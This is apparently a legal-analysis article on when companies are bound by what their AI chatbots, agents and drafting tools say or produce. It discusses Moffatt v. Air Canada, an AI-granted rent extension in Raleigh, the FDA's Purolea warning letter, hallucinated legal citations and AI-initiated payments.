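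Some parts of the test still apply to AI agents. Instructions are evidence of purpose, and an operator who tells a model to look for pricing errors and buy before anyone corrects them comes close to what the Singapore judges described. The longer period for assessing knowledge also matters more for AI agents than it did for Boonen's algorithm, because agents often produce logs and alerts that staff can read before the deal closes. Neither part helps when the instructions were innocent and nobody looked at the logs.

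Mance's approach handles that case better because it does not require a programmer with guilty knowledge. Article 8 of the Model Law has a similar advantage because it covers what the other party knew or should have known. The Model Law's drafters considered a general rule for inferring a party's state of mind from its system's design and the circumstances in which it deployed the system, but they left the matter to judges. For language models, a test based on what a reasonable person would have noticed in the output seems more workable than looking for someone who predicted it.

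### Promises the developer never set out to make

The Hangzhou claim over the invented university campus failed at the first question. The app's promise did not express the developer's intent, so the user had no offer to accept and the court had no need to consider mistake.

This is closer to *Quoine* than it first appears. B2C2 had put its algorithm on an exchange to make trades, and nobody doubted that the trades were meant to be B2C2's. The Hangzhou developer had not given its app a comparable task. Under Article 7 of the Model Law, the claimant would have had to show that the developer was using the app for that purpose, but the person using it at the time was arguably the claimant himself.

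The court also rejected a negligence claim. It treated the app as a service, not a product, so the user had to prove fault. The developer had warned users that answers could be wrong and taken reasonable technical steps to improve accuracy, and the user had not proved that the false answer caused him an actual loss. The warnings and the lack of loss would matter in other countries too, although their rules on careless statements differ.

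A pending American suit concerns a contract that ChatGPT purported to sign. If UETA governs the dispute, a name generated by the model is not by itself a signature, because a person must have adopted it with the intention of signing. The claimant would need to connect the signature to a person or company that used ChatGPT to make agreements of that kind. If the claimant can, E-SIGN and UETA prevent the defendant from avoiding the contract merely because software produced the signature.

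## Deciding when a customer may hold an institution to what its AI said

A customer who cannot prove a contract may still have a claim based on what the institution's AI system told them. This often matters when the system grants extra time to pay. Suppose a landlord's system tells a tenant in arrears that they can pay at the end of the month. The tenant gives nothing in return for the extra time, because they already owe the money, so at common law the promise does not usually change the lease. The tenant must then rely on negligent misrepresentation, promissory estoppel or waiver.

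| Doctrine | What the claimant must show | What the claimant can usually get |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent misrepresentation | The institution owed the claimant a duty to take care over what it said; the statement was untrue or misleading; the institution was careless in making it; the claimant reasonably relied on it and lost by doing so | Money to make good the loss |
| Promissory estoppel | The institution made a clear promise and should have expected the claimant to act on it; the claimant did act on it; going back on it would be unjust | As much of the promise as justice requires, though some courts allow it only as a defence |
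| Waiver | The institution had a right, knew that it had it, and showed by words or conduct that it was giving it up | The institution cannot use the right while the waiver lasts |

Misrepresentation concerns facts, such as a company's refund policy. "You can pay on the 30th" is a promise about the future, and courts generally do not treat a broken promise as a careless misstatement. Estoppel covers promises, but the customer must have acted on them. Waiver can succeed even if the customer has suffered no loss, but the institution can often withdraw it by giving reasonable notice, unless the customer has already relied on it.

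The 1877 English case *Hughes v. Metropolitan Railway* shows how estoppel can suspend a deadline. A landlord gave a railway company six months to repair the buildings it rented from him. The company suggested that he buy back its lease instead, and put off the repairs while they talked. The talks failed, and he tried to evict the company when the original six months ran out. The House of Lords refused to let him, because the negotiations had led the company to believe the deadline was on hold.

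### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's statement, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), is a misrepresentation case. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to a screenshot quoted in the ruling, the chatbot answered that customers who needed to travel immediately "or have already travelled" could claim the reduced rate by sending in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not consider requests after the trip.

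Moffatt bought a ticket from Vancouver to Toronto that day and a ticket back five days later, for a total of C$1,640.36. An Air Canada employee had told Moffatt by phone that the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way, but there was no evidence that they had discussed claiming it after the trip. Moffatt applied for the reduced fare on 17 November. In February 2023 another employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Moffatt and Air Canada could not agree on a refund.

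Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, found every element of negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer. The chatbot's answer was wrong, and Moffatt relied on it, since Moffatt would not otherwise have flown at the last minute for the full fare. Moffatt had asked about the discount before booking and applied for it within days, which supported the finding of reliance.

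The finding of carelessness had the least support. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so Rivers did not discuss in the ruling how the airline had built, tested or monitored it. Rivers simply found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A company with records of its testing would have had more evidence to offer, as the Hangzhou developer did.

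Air Canada also argued that it could not be liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot". The tribunal summarized this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and news reports often attribute that wording to the airline. Rivers called it "a remarkable submission", and the airline never explained it. Rivers answered that the chatbot was part of the website, and that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. The argument as the airline put it would have failed even if a human had given the information, because companies are regularly liable for what their staff tell customers.

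The award was meant to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the misstatement. Rivers accepted C$380 as the base fare for each flight, since Air Canada had offered no other figure, and added the taxes and charges that Moffatt would have paid anyway, for a total of C$979.48. He subtracted that from his C$1,630.36 total for the original tickets and awarded the difference of C$650.88. With C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, the airline had to pay C$812.02. Two arithmetic errors cost Moffatt C$20. Rivers understated the original total by C$10 and overstated the discounted total by C$10, so the correct difference was C$670.88.

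This sum is consistent with both enforcing the chatbot's promise and applying the ordinary measure of damages for misrepresentation. An accurate chatbot would have told Moffatt to apply before flying, and Moffatt could then probably have got the lower fare. The two measures would give different results if the chatbot had invented a discount that the airline never offered. A claimant who would have bought the same ticket anyway would then have lost nothing by believing the chatbot, and would need a contract or an estoppel to get the discount.

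The ruling binds almost nobody except the two parties. The law firm AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal* explains that the tribunal is an online body for claims of up to C$5,000 and that its decisions are not binding precedent, even for its own members. Rivers decided the case on written submissions. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Air Canada also relied on its tariff, the standard terms on which it carries passengers, but did not produce the relevant part, so the case leaves open whether a well-drafted contract term would have defeated the claim. A court elsewhere may still find the reasoning about the website persuasive, and the Hamm court in Germany took a similar view of a medical practice's chatbot.

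### The rent extension in Raleigh

Laura Mack, a tenant of Colony Townhome Apartments in Raleigh, North Carolina, owed $3,934.17 in rent. On 8 November 2026 she received an email signed with the complex's name, asking when she wanted to pay. She said she would pay at the end of the month, and the reply read, "Paying on November 30, the last day of the month, works." The local broadcaster WRAL examined the emails, and other outlets relayed its reporting. The newsletter article *Woman Evicted After Landlord’s AI Assistant Allegedly Said She Could Delay $3,934* (DRMahfouz, 2026) gives the fullest timeline. Mack received an eviction notice on 16 November, tried to challenge it at the county courthouse on 19 November, and lost her home the same day.

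Mack says a leasing-office employee then told her that the complex's AI assistant, Olivia, had written the emails and granted the extension by mistake. On 20 November the complex's spokesperson, Alfred Leach, said only that the owners were gathering information. At that point the company had not confirmed that Olivia wrote the emails or had authority to approve extensions, or that any employee had read the exchange. On 24 November, according to The Mary Sue's *How did a North Carolina tenant get evicted because of AI?* (2026), Leach said that Mack had already been given notice of the eviction and that "a payment arrangement would not change the court-ordered lockout".

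Mack was living in a hotel while she tried to reverse the eviction in court, according to *Landlord's AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman* (Landymore, 2026).

The landlord would probably struggle to disown the emails. They carried its name, and in December 2025 it had told residents that the new AI agent could handle their questions about rent and maintenance. That announcement is good evidence of apparent authority to discuss payment dates, but weaker evidence of authority to postpone an eviction, which a tenant might expect a manager to decide. If an employee wrote the emails after all, the landlord's position is worse.

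#### Whether the email was a promise to let her stay

The email accepted a payment date but did not mention the eviction. The landlord can argue that the two sides agreed only on when Mack would pay, because a tenant who loses her home still owes the rent. But Mack believed she had until 30 November to pay or find somewhere else to live (Corsi, 2026, *Woman Gets Evicted Despite Having Written Confirmation Of Rent Extension*).

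The rest of the correspondence helps her case. One message sympathised with her about a hole in her bathroom ceiling, which reads as though she would go on living there. A reasonable tenant who knew of no court case would probably have understood the exchange as permission to stay until the end of the month. That is harder to say of a tenant who knew a court had already ordered her out, because she would have had reason to ask whether the new date affected the order.

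The dates suggest that such an order already existed. In North Carolina a landlord must sue for possession, in a small-claims procedure called summary ejectment. Zach Tooman of Legal Aid of North Carolina told tenants in WHQR's *Hopewood's landlord allegedly refuses to accept rent payments* (2022) that a sheriff removes a tenant only with a writ of possession, which follows the court case, and that the whole process takes several weeks. Mack's eviction came only eleven days after the email. A tenant also has ten days to appeal a magistrate's judgment, and the landlord normally cannot get the writ until those days have passed. If the notice of 16 November announced the sheriff's visit, the judgment must date from 6 November at the latest, two days before the first email.

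That strengthens Leach's answer but does not settle the dispute. A judgment for possession allows but does not require a landlord to take the home back, and landlords sometimes agree to wait when a tenant offers to pay. So a clear promise to wait until 30 November could have bound the landlord even after the judgment. It remains unclear whether this email was such a promise.

#### What she did or gave up

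Reliance is the least certain part of Mack's case. The reports describe her relief at the email, but to show reliance she needs to point to something she did, or failed to do, because of the email.

She might have paid sooner, but that would help only if she could have raised nearly $4,000 before 19 November and the landlord would have accepted it. She might also have started looking for another home on 8 November instead of 16 November. Losing eight days of searching matters to someone who ended up in a hotel, but it would probably justify only modest compensation.

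An appeal is the most valuable thing Mack could have given up. The City of Raleigh's *Evictions and Foreclosures* refers to the new trial that follows an appeal from a magistrate's judgment. Mack still had time to appeal when the email arrived if the magistrate ruled between 29 October and 6 November, but not if the ruling came earlier. A tenant who lets the deadline pass because her landlord has apparently agreed to wait loses a chance to defend her home. Mack would still have had to explain how she could win the new trial while owing the rent, and a tenant who appeals can usually stay in the meantime only by paying rent to the court as it falls due.

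Proving reliance was easier for Moffatt, whose actions were recorded in two tickets and a refund application. Tenants usually rely on an extension by not acting, so they have to prove what they would otherwise have done. Emails to a relative about a loan, or a cancelled appointment with a legal aid office, could be better evidence for Mack than anything in Olivia's messages.

#### Which doctrine fits

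Misrepresentation fits poorly because the key sentence was a promise. Mack could argue that asking for a payment date without mentioning an imminent lockout was misleading because it implied that none was coming. That argument fails if she already knew about the lockout, as Leach says she did.

Promissory estoppel fits the facts better, but North Carolina limits it. In *Home Electric v. Hall & Underdown* (1987), the state's Court of Appeals refused to let a claimant use the doctrine to sue for damages. North Carolina courts mainly allow it as a defence against someone who tries to enforce a right they had promised not to use. It would have suited Mack's case best before the lockout, when she could have used it to stop the landlord enforcing the judgment early. Now that the landlord has possession, she has to persuade a court to reverse the lockout.

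Waiver may be Mack's best argument, because she would not have to prove loss. The landlord must have known of its right to possession, because it had gone to court to get it. Intention is harder to show. If no employee knew of the email, the landlord can say that nobody chose to give up the right. But courts often infer that choice from outward conduct, and a landlord that puts an AI agent in charge of rent questions has made the agent's messages its conduct towards tenants. The landlord would then argue that the notice of 16 November withdrew any waiver. That notice gave Mack three days, which seems short for someone who had been told she had two more weeks.

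Mack might win and still not get her home back. The email gave her eleven days beyond the date of the eviction, and by December those days had passed. She described her claim narrowly: "If you told me till the 30th, I'll get out by the 30th." On that view, the natural remedy is compensation for a hotel and an emergency move, unless she can also show that she would have paid in full on 30 November and that the landlord would then have let her stay.

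### Correct information elsewhere

Institutions often answer these claims by pointing to a page or document that had the right information. Air Canada's version of this defense was unusually strong, since the correct page was one click away from the chatbot's wrong answer. It lost because it could not explain why a customer should trust the page titled "Bereavement travel" more than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

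The defence is much stronger if the customer has seen the correct information. A passenger who had read the airline's page and then chosen to believe the chatbot would have had to explain why. Leach has this stronger defence if Mack already had notice of her eviction, as Leach argues, but it matters when she learned of the lockout. If she learned of it before 8 November, she could reasonably have read the email as a change of plan, because landlords do change their minds when a tenant offers to pay. If she first learned of it on 16 November, the notice ended her reliance that day but cannot make her earlier reliance unreasonable.

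### Telling customers that they are dealing with an AI

Landymore reports that Olivia's messages normally carry a label identifying them as AI-generated, but the ones Mack received had none. Mack thought she was writing to someone in the office, partly because the sender knew about her ceiling. Bisnow's *AI Is Coming For Delinquent Renters* describes a rent-collection assistant from the company EliseAI, used by other landlords, that many tenants did not realise was software. It introduced itself with a human name and identified itself as a virtual assistant only if a tenant asked, although its email signatures sometimes disclosed that it was one.

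An AI label would have helped the landlord less than it might expect. In *Moffatt*, both sides accepted that the customer was not chatting with an employee, and the customer still won. A customer who knows that a machine wrote an answer can still reasonably rely on it, unless a sensible customer would expect the machine to be wrong about that subject. A company that directs customers to its AI system for answers about rent can hardly argue that they should have ignored those answers. A label would matter more if the answer were strange, but it is not strange to give a tenant who is behind on rent three more weeks to pay.

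Jim Burgin, a North Carolina state senator, has tried for three years to pass a "Bot Bill" that would require businesses to tell people when they are communicating with an AI, but it has not advanced. Burgin told WRAL that "notification is one thing, and I think liability is another". If his bill had been law, Mack would have known that Olivia was an AI, but a court would still have had to decide whether the landlord must keep to the date.

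### Disclaimers

*Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1964) established liability for careless statements in English law, but the defendant, a bank, won because of a disclaimer. It had given a favourable report on a customer's finances, stating that it did so "without responsibility". The House of Lords held that the advertising agency that relied on the report could not then claim that the bank had accepted responsibility for it.

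Consumers have more protection. In *Smith v. Eric S. Bush* (1990), a surveyor valued a modest house for a mortgage lender and disclaimed liability to the buyer. The House of Lords held the disclaimer unreasonable under a 1977 statute that limits such terms. The surveyor knew that the buyer would probably rely on the valuation, and ordinary buyers could seldom afford a second one. A customer whose only practical way to reach a company is its chatbot could make a similar argument.

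A disclaimer's effect also depends on what the system is for. A general warning that answers may be wrong helped the Hangzhou developer, whose app would discuss almost anything. It helps a landlord less when the system answers questions about the landlord's own tenancies, because only the landlord has the correct information. The usual notice that information "may be inaccurate" also covers promises poorly, because it warns tenants about factual errors, not that the landlord may ignore a date it has just agreed to.

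A specific limit works better because it changes what the customer can reasonably believe. Colony could have ended each email by stating that the assistant cannot change a due date or delay an eviction, and that only a named manager can do so, in writing. A tenant who had read this could not easily claim to have relied on Olivia's answer. The statement would have to appear in the message itself, because a notice sent to residents eleven months earlier is easy to forget. Staff would also have to follow it, because if they routinely honoured the dates Olivia agreed, tenants would learn to trust those dates despite the warning.

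Many leases contain a similar limit, a clause saying that the landlord can waive its rights only in a signed document. Such a clause would be a serious obstacle for Mack, but American courts sometimes hold that a landlord has waived the clause itself by repeatedly accepting late rent or agreeing to informal extensions. An email that ends "Best regards, Colony Townhome Apartments" might also count as the signed document, because a typed name can be a signature under the electronic transactions laws.

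## Approving AI-written regulatory records and filings

A customer who wants to hold a company to a generated message has to show that they agreed to it or acted on it, but a regulator usually doesn't have to show either. A legally required document counts as the company's statement once the company files it, signs it or keeps it in its records, even if nobody there has read it.

Filing is the simplest case. A company that files a quarterly report with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, asserts that its contents are true.

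When a document needs a signature, the law often defines what the signature means, so a signer who intended to confirm only the formatting has still certified everything the law says the signature certifies.

Companies overlook required records more easily than filings, because the records may never leave the building. A drug manufacturer must keep written specifications and procedures and show them to inspectors who ask. A record like this counts as released once staff start working from it. A company that reviews documents only just before submission will therefore miss every record it never submits.

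### One sentence from draft to filing

Suppose a listed manufacturer uses a language model to draft part of its quarterly report, and the draft includes the sentence "Revenue rose 12 percent to $84 million because of stronger demand."

An accountant first checks the sentence against its sources. Both figures match the ledger, but the explanation is wrong. The company sold fewer units than a year earlier, and revenue rose only because it raised its prices. The accountant corrects the sentence and notes which records support the new version.

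This check can only test claims that are in the draft, so an expert has to look for what is missing. The company's financial controller knows that its largest customer gave notice last week, and adds a paragraph about losing the customer. The draft left this out because nobody had given the model the customer's letter. The company should then lock the text, so that any later change, even to the formatting, goes back to a reviewer.

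Next, the chief executive and the chief financial officer certify the report. Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after a run of accounting scandals, directs the SEC to require this, and the SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* put the requirement into effect the same year. Under the text in the U.S. Code (2010), each officer certifies that:

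- they have reviewed the report
- to their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits no material fact that would make it misleading
- to their knowledge, the financial information fairly presents the company's condition and results in all material respects
- they are responsible for the company's internal controls, have evaluated them and have reported their conclusions
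- they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses in those controls, and about any fraud by managers or by employees with a significant role in them.

They also state whether the controls have changed significantly since that evaluation. The company then submits the report, and after that, correcting it usually requires a public amendment.

Both officers certify that they reviewed the report, not that they wrote it or traced the 12 percent to the ledger. Much of what they certify is limited to what they know, and for that they can rely on the accountant and the controller. The statement that they reviewed the report has no such limit, so an officer who signs without reading it has certified something they know to be false, even if every figure is correct. An officer who read only an AI-generated summary would also be in a doubtful position, because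 the certificate refers to the report itself.

The part about controls also applies to the drafting system. If a model writes text for the report, the steps for checking that text are part of the process the officers say they have evaluated. They would struggle to defend that evaluation if they did not know which parts a model had drafted.

### The FDA's warning letter to Purolea

Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a homeopathic drug manufacturer in Livonia, Michigan, had AI agents write its records and did not review them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected the facility from 28 to 30 October 2025 and reported its findings in *Warning Letter 320-26-58*, dated 2 April 2026. According to Manufacturing Chemist, people in the industry believe the letter is the first enforcement action to name the misuse of AI as a breach of drug manufacturing rules.

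Purolea told the inspectors that it had used AI agents to create three kinds of document. Product specifications define what a finished drug must contain and which tests it must pass. Procedures describe how staff should do the work. Master production or control records contain the standard instructions for making a product, from which staff prepare the record for each batch. Current good manufacturing practice (CGMP) rules require manufacturers to have all three. Purolea used these records internally to run its factory, and the FDA's objection did not depend on whether the company had filed them.

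Those rules also require a quality unit, a person or group with the authority to approve or reject what the factory does. Under 21 CFR 211.22(c), the unit must approve or reject procedures and specifications that affect the drug's quality. The FDA applied this rule unchanged to AI-generated documents. A company that uses AI to help create documents must review them to ensure they are "accurate and actually compliant with CGMP", and Purolea's failure to do so was a violation.

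Accuracy and compliance need different checks. A procedure can describe precisely how staff mix a cream and still omit a step that the law requires. Purolea's records seem to have had this kind of gap. 21 CFR 211.100 requires process validation before a manufacturer distributes a drug, meaning evidence that the process reliably produces a drug that meets its specifications. The inspectors found that Purolea had done none. When they pointed this out, the company replied that it had not known about the requirement because it had never appeared in its AI agent's output.

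That reply is no defence, because the duty belongs to the manufacturer and the FDA does not have to prove what the manufacturer knew. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court upheld a company president's criminal conviction under the same Act because he had the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation. The prosecution did not have to prove that he intended it.

The reply also shows how a company can review its documents and still overlook missing requirements. Purolea used AI both to write its documents and to learn what the law required. A reviewer who checked the documents against the AI agent's account of the law would have found nothing missing. The reviewer needs a list of requirements from a separate source, which in this case could have been the regulations themselves.

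Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time the FDA wrote to it. If it starts again and uses AI for work that the CGMP rules cover, an "authorized human representative" of its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". This covers advice as well as documents, so if an employee asks an AI agent whether a batch needs another test and it answers no, someone from the quality unit has to clear that answer. The FDA also asked Purolea to notify it before restarting production, and said the company should hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation.

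A warning letter sets out the agency's view of the facts and the law, and no court has ruled on this one. The restart condition applies only to Purolea, but the duty to review applies to every company that makes finished drugs for the US market. BioPharm International (2026) concludes from the letter that AI-assisted drafting is acceptable only when the resulting document goes through the company's quality controls. A lawyer quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) cautioned that the letter does not mean the agency opposes AI.

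#### The violations that had nothing to do with AI

Most of the letter concerns other failures, any one of which could have brought a warning letter even if the company had never used AI. Inspectors saw insects, filth, leaves and clutter in several areas of the facility, and a loading door that opened directly onto the manufacturing space. Purolea released products without testing them for microbes. It did not properly test its ingredients and relied on suppliers' certificates without establishing that the suppliers' tests were reliable. It also sold products labelled as relief for shingles and genital herpes without the approval that new drugs need.

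Quality Digest argues that these are the real problems and that everything in the letter about AI is "downstream of them". That convincingly explains why Purolea got into trouble. The FDA listed the AI finding under a wider failure of the quality unit, which had also not ensured that anyone reviewed batch records before release. A company that sells untested drugs from a dirty building would probably have neglected validation regardless of its software's output. But a clean factory that adopted AI-written specifications without reading them would still breach its duty to review generated documents, and its managers might be slower to notice because everything else looked in order.

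### Knowledge, recklessness and reasonable inquiry

The FDA could find a violation without considering what anyone at Purolea believed. Under other laws on false documents, a violation depends on what the person believed, and the standard varies by law.

Knowledge is the hardest element to prove. 18 U.S.C. 1001 makes it a crime to "knowingly and willfully" make a materially false statement in a matter within the jurisdiction of the federal government, or to make or use a document knowing that it contains one. The usual maximum sentence is five years in prison. The statute does not require a signature, so a false internal record could qualify if a company used it to mislead an inspector. But a manager who honestly believes a generated figure does not commit this offence, even if a quick check would have exposed the error. The main exception is that American courts generally treat people as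 knowing the truth if they suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it.

Recklessness is a lower standard that is enough for a claim under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main anti-fraud rule. Courts usually describe it as an extreme departure from ordinary care, where the defendant knew of the danger of misleading investors or the danger was too obvious to miss. According to a guide to section 302 on Mondaq, serious deficiencies in a company's disclosure controls would support an allegation of recklessness, and the SEC could act against a company for inadequate controls even if they had not led to a defective disclosure. So if a company publishes a model's draft without any source check, investors gain useful evidence against the company, even if no employee knew the draft was wrong.

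Reasonable inquiry is the most demanding standard for the signer. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer or unrepresented party who signs or files a paper in a US federal civil case certifies that they have made an inquiry that was reasonable in the circumstances. They also certify that, as far as they know after that inquiry, the legal arguments are based on existing law or a serious argument for changing it, and the factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to. A signer who makes no inquiry breaks the rule even if they sincerely believe the paper is correct.

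The table applies the three standards to someone who signs an AI-written document containing a material falsehood. In practice, each standard applies to a different kind of document.

| What the signer did | Knowledge (section 1001) | Recklessness (Rule 10b-5) | Reasonable inquiry (Rule 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew that the statement was false | Liable | Liable | In breach |
| Suspected it and avoided finding out | Usually liable | Liable | In breach |
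| Ignored an obvious warning, such as a figure that contradicted the ledger | Not liable on that alone | Probably liable | In breach |
| Did not check, and had no particular reason for suspicion | Not liable | Usually not liable | Usually in breach |
| Checked carefully and missed the error | Not liable | Not liable | Not in breach |

The fourth row matters most for AI-written text, because a busy signer has little reason to suspect fluent prose. Section 1001 does not cover that signer, and securities fraud law usually doesn't either. But as people learn that language models invent things, signers who knew a model wrote the text will find it harder to claim they had no warning. That could gradually move cases from the fourth row to the third.

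Section 302 requires the officer to state without qualification that they reviewed the report, but lets them limit their statements about its contents to what they know.

Section 1001 also exempts papers that a party or its lawyer submits to a judge in a court case. Filing a brief that cites invented cases is therefore not an offence under that section, and judges deal with lawyers who do so mainly under Rule 11 and their own power to punish misconduct.

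The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in New York. According to Charlotin's entry in the public database *AI Hallucination Cases*, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted purported copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

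Castel, using the wording of Rule 11, wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". But he based the fine on more than a careless inquiry. Federal courts in New York have generally required bad faith when a judge raises sanctions without a request from the other side, and Castel found it in the lawyers' "acts of conscious avoidance" and misleading statements after the problem came to light. Their conduct moved from the fourth row of the table to the second when they defended the cases despite having every reason to look them up.

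### Counting court papers with invented citations

The best counts of people signing text they had not checked come from court filings. It is easy to prove that a cited case was invented, the other side has a reason to look, and the judge's decision is often public. Unchecked signatures are much harder to count in regulatory records, since many stay inside the company until an inspector asks for them.

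Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started the database in April 2025 to find out whether invented citations were a problem. By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334 cases (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Lawyers, whose profession requires them to know what they are signing, therefore account for roughly a third of the cases.

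The total counts decisions, not errors. Charlotin includes cases in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on material invented by AI, and some in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. The database leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed and those that a judge noticed but did not write about. Coverage is best for the United States, where court information is easiest to obtain. Lee (2026) reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that a separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026.

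The database therefore shows that lawyers and litigants in many countries have filed text without checking it, and that courts hold the filer responsible. It cannot show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many filings people draft with AI. It also cannot show how many errors reviewers catch before filing, because those errors never reach a judge. Charlotin told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered.

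Such a count may miss errors that no one complains about. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) instead audited 111 million references in 2.5 million research papers. Its conservative estimate was 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone, and checks by preprint sites and journals had caught only a fraction of them. The figure does not transfer directly to court filings, where an opponent reads every page looking for faults, but opponents miss errors too. In *Elizondo v. City of Laredo*, quoted in the UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*, the court urged all parties to flag citation errors because they might otherwise "persist undetected".

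#### Whether the problem is shrinking

The number of cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 so far when Robert wrote. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools.

Some of the fall from the first quarter to the third may be due to delay in adding cases. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. But Ochsner reported in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* that the total was only 712 in December 2025, when five or six new cases were arriving a day. Even a full month at that rate would not supply the other 232, so Charlotin has probably added a good number of older decisions since then. The counts for the most recent quarters are likely to grow in the same way, although the fall looks too large for delay alone to explain.

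The errors are also changing. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed that they now often appear as false quotations or misstatements of the law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). These are harder to find than a case that does not exist, so a falling count of errors could partly reflect ones that judges and opponents no longer notice.

The standard for a reasonable inquiry should change with them. Hicks matches each kind of mistake with a check that can catch it. A free lookup tool can show that a cited case does not exist, but only a careful reading can show that a real case does not support the point. A citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a decision, shows whether a court has overturned it. Catching an argument that would damage the client takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case. A signer who runs only the lookup will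 catch only nonexistent cases, which are the easiest of these errors to find and possibly the one that better models are already making rarer.

A second AI system cannot fully replace reading the source. In a 2025 study cited by the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering still gave false answers 17 to 33 percent of the time. Newer tools are probably better, but the person who signs remains responsible for any errors they miss. Courts are starting to make this responsibility explicit. *Handling Hallucinations* describes a change to one US state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited".

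Sanctions can go beyond a fine. A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in an insurance dispute after fictitious citations appeared in three filings, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. The judge also ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs.

### Deloitte's partial refund

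Deloitte had trained its staff to check AI outputs, but a report it wrote for the Australian government still contained invented sources. The employment department had hired the consultancy in December 2024, for about A$440,000, to review the IT system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Paoli (2025) reported that the final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited academic papers that did not exist and included a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment. Because the report was written for a client and carried no statutory certificate, the consequences came mainly through the contract.

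A department spokesperson confirmed to CFO Dive that Deloitte had refunded more than A$97,000 of its fee. The finance department gave a Senate hearing the exact figure of A$97,587, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). That is about 22 percent of the contract's original value. The employment department said the substance of the review still stood, and Deloitte supplied a corrected version.

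In a letter to the finance department dated 2 September 2025, Deloitte (2025) explained how the errors got in. At the end of the project, the team used AI tools for two jobs that it classed as publishing tasks. It used them to shorten an existing summary of a court case and to "complete and format" the citations, for which staff gave the tools the source list and the draft citations. The department had agreed to the use of an AI system for analysing computer code, but the citation errors did not come from that use.

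A model told to complete a citation while formatting it may invent whatever is missing. Some of the resulting references credited real academics with works they had not written. The danger was greater because the experts had finished the analysis and the remaining work looked clerical. A rule that any change to a locked text goes back to a reviewer is meant for this situation, and the reviewer would have had to look up each altered reference.

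Deloitte's two explanations of its review are hard to reconcile. In the September letter, Deloitte said staff had reviewed the AI outputs before using them and had corrected some errors but not all. On 14 October its chief executive apologised to the employment department and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). Both could be true if someone read the citations but did not compare them with the sources, a step Deloitte's own training required. A log of who had checked each footnote, and against what, would have shown whether this happened. It would probably also have exposed the invented works before the report went out, because reviewers could not have recorded a source for a book that does not exist.

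## Controlling payments started by AI agents

A payment that an AI agent sends by mistake may become impossible to recover within seconds, so the sender has to catch most errors beforehand. Deloitte, by contrast, was able to replace its faulty report with a corrected one.

### From the instruction to settlement

Suppose the owner of a small company tells an AI agent, "Pay Harlow Supplies what we owe them." The agent searches the company's email and finds an invoice for $4,800 and a reminder about it. It treats them as two bills and creates a payment order for $9,600. The order contains an amount, an account number and a date, but not the owner's words.

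The bank applies its security procedure, the checks it has agreed on with the customer to show that an order is genuine. These might include a password, a code from a registered device or a digital signature. The agent has valid credentials, so the order passes. The bank executes the order by sending the payment on, and settlement follows when the banks have finally exchanged the money.

The agent made its mistake while reading the emails, but the bank checked only who had sent the order. The bank had never seen the invoice, so an order for $9,600 looked normal. Someone had to compare the order with the invoice while the payment could still be stopped, and how long that is depends on the payment method.

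| Payment method | Last point at which the payer can normally stop it | Time this leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Wire transfer | Before the payer's bank accepts the order, usually by executing it | Minutes or hours, or longer if the order has a future date |
| Card | Before the card issuer approves the charge; the merchant can still cancel until it submits the charge for settlement | Seconds, or often a day or so if the merchant helps |
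| Instant bank payment | Before the payer's bank sends it into the instant payment system | Seconds |
| Blockchain transfer | Before the wallet signs the transaction and broadcasts it to the network | Almost none, unless the wallet imposes a delay |

### Who bears the loss under US law

American law has separate rules for business payments and wires, for electronic transfers from consumer accounts, and for credit cards.

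#### Business payments and wires

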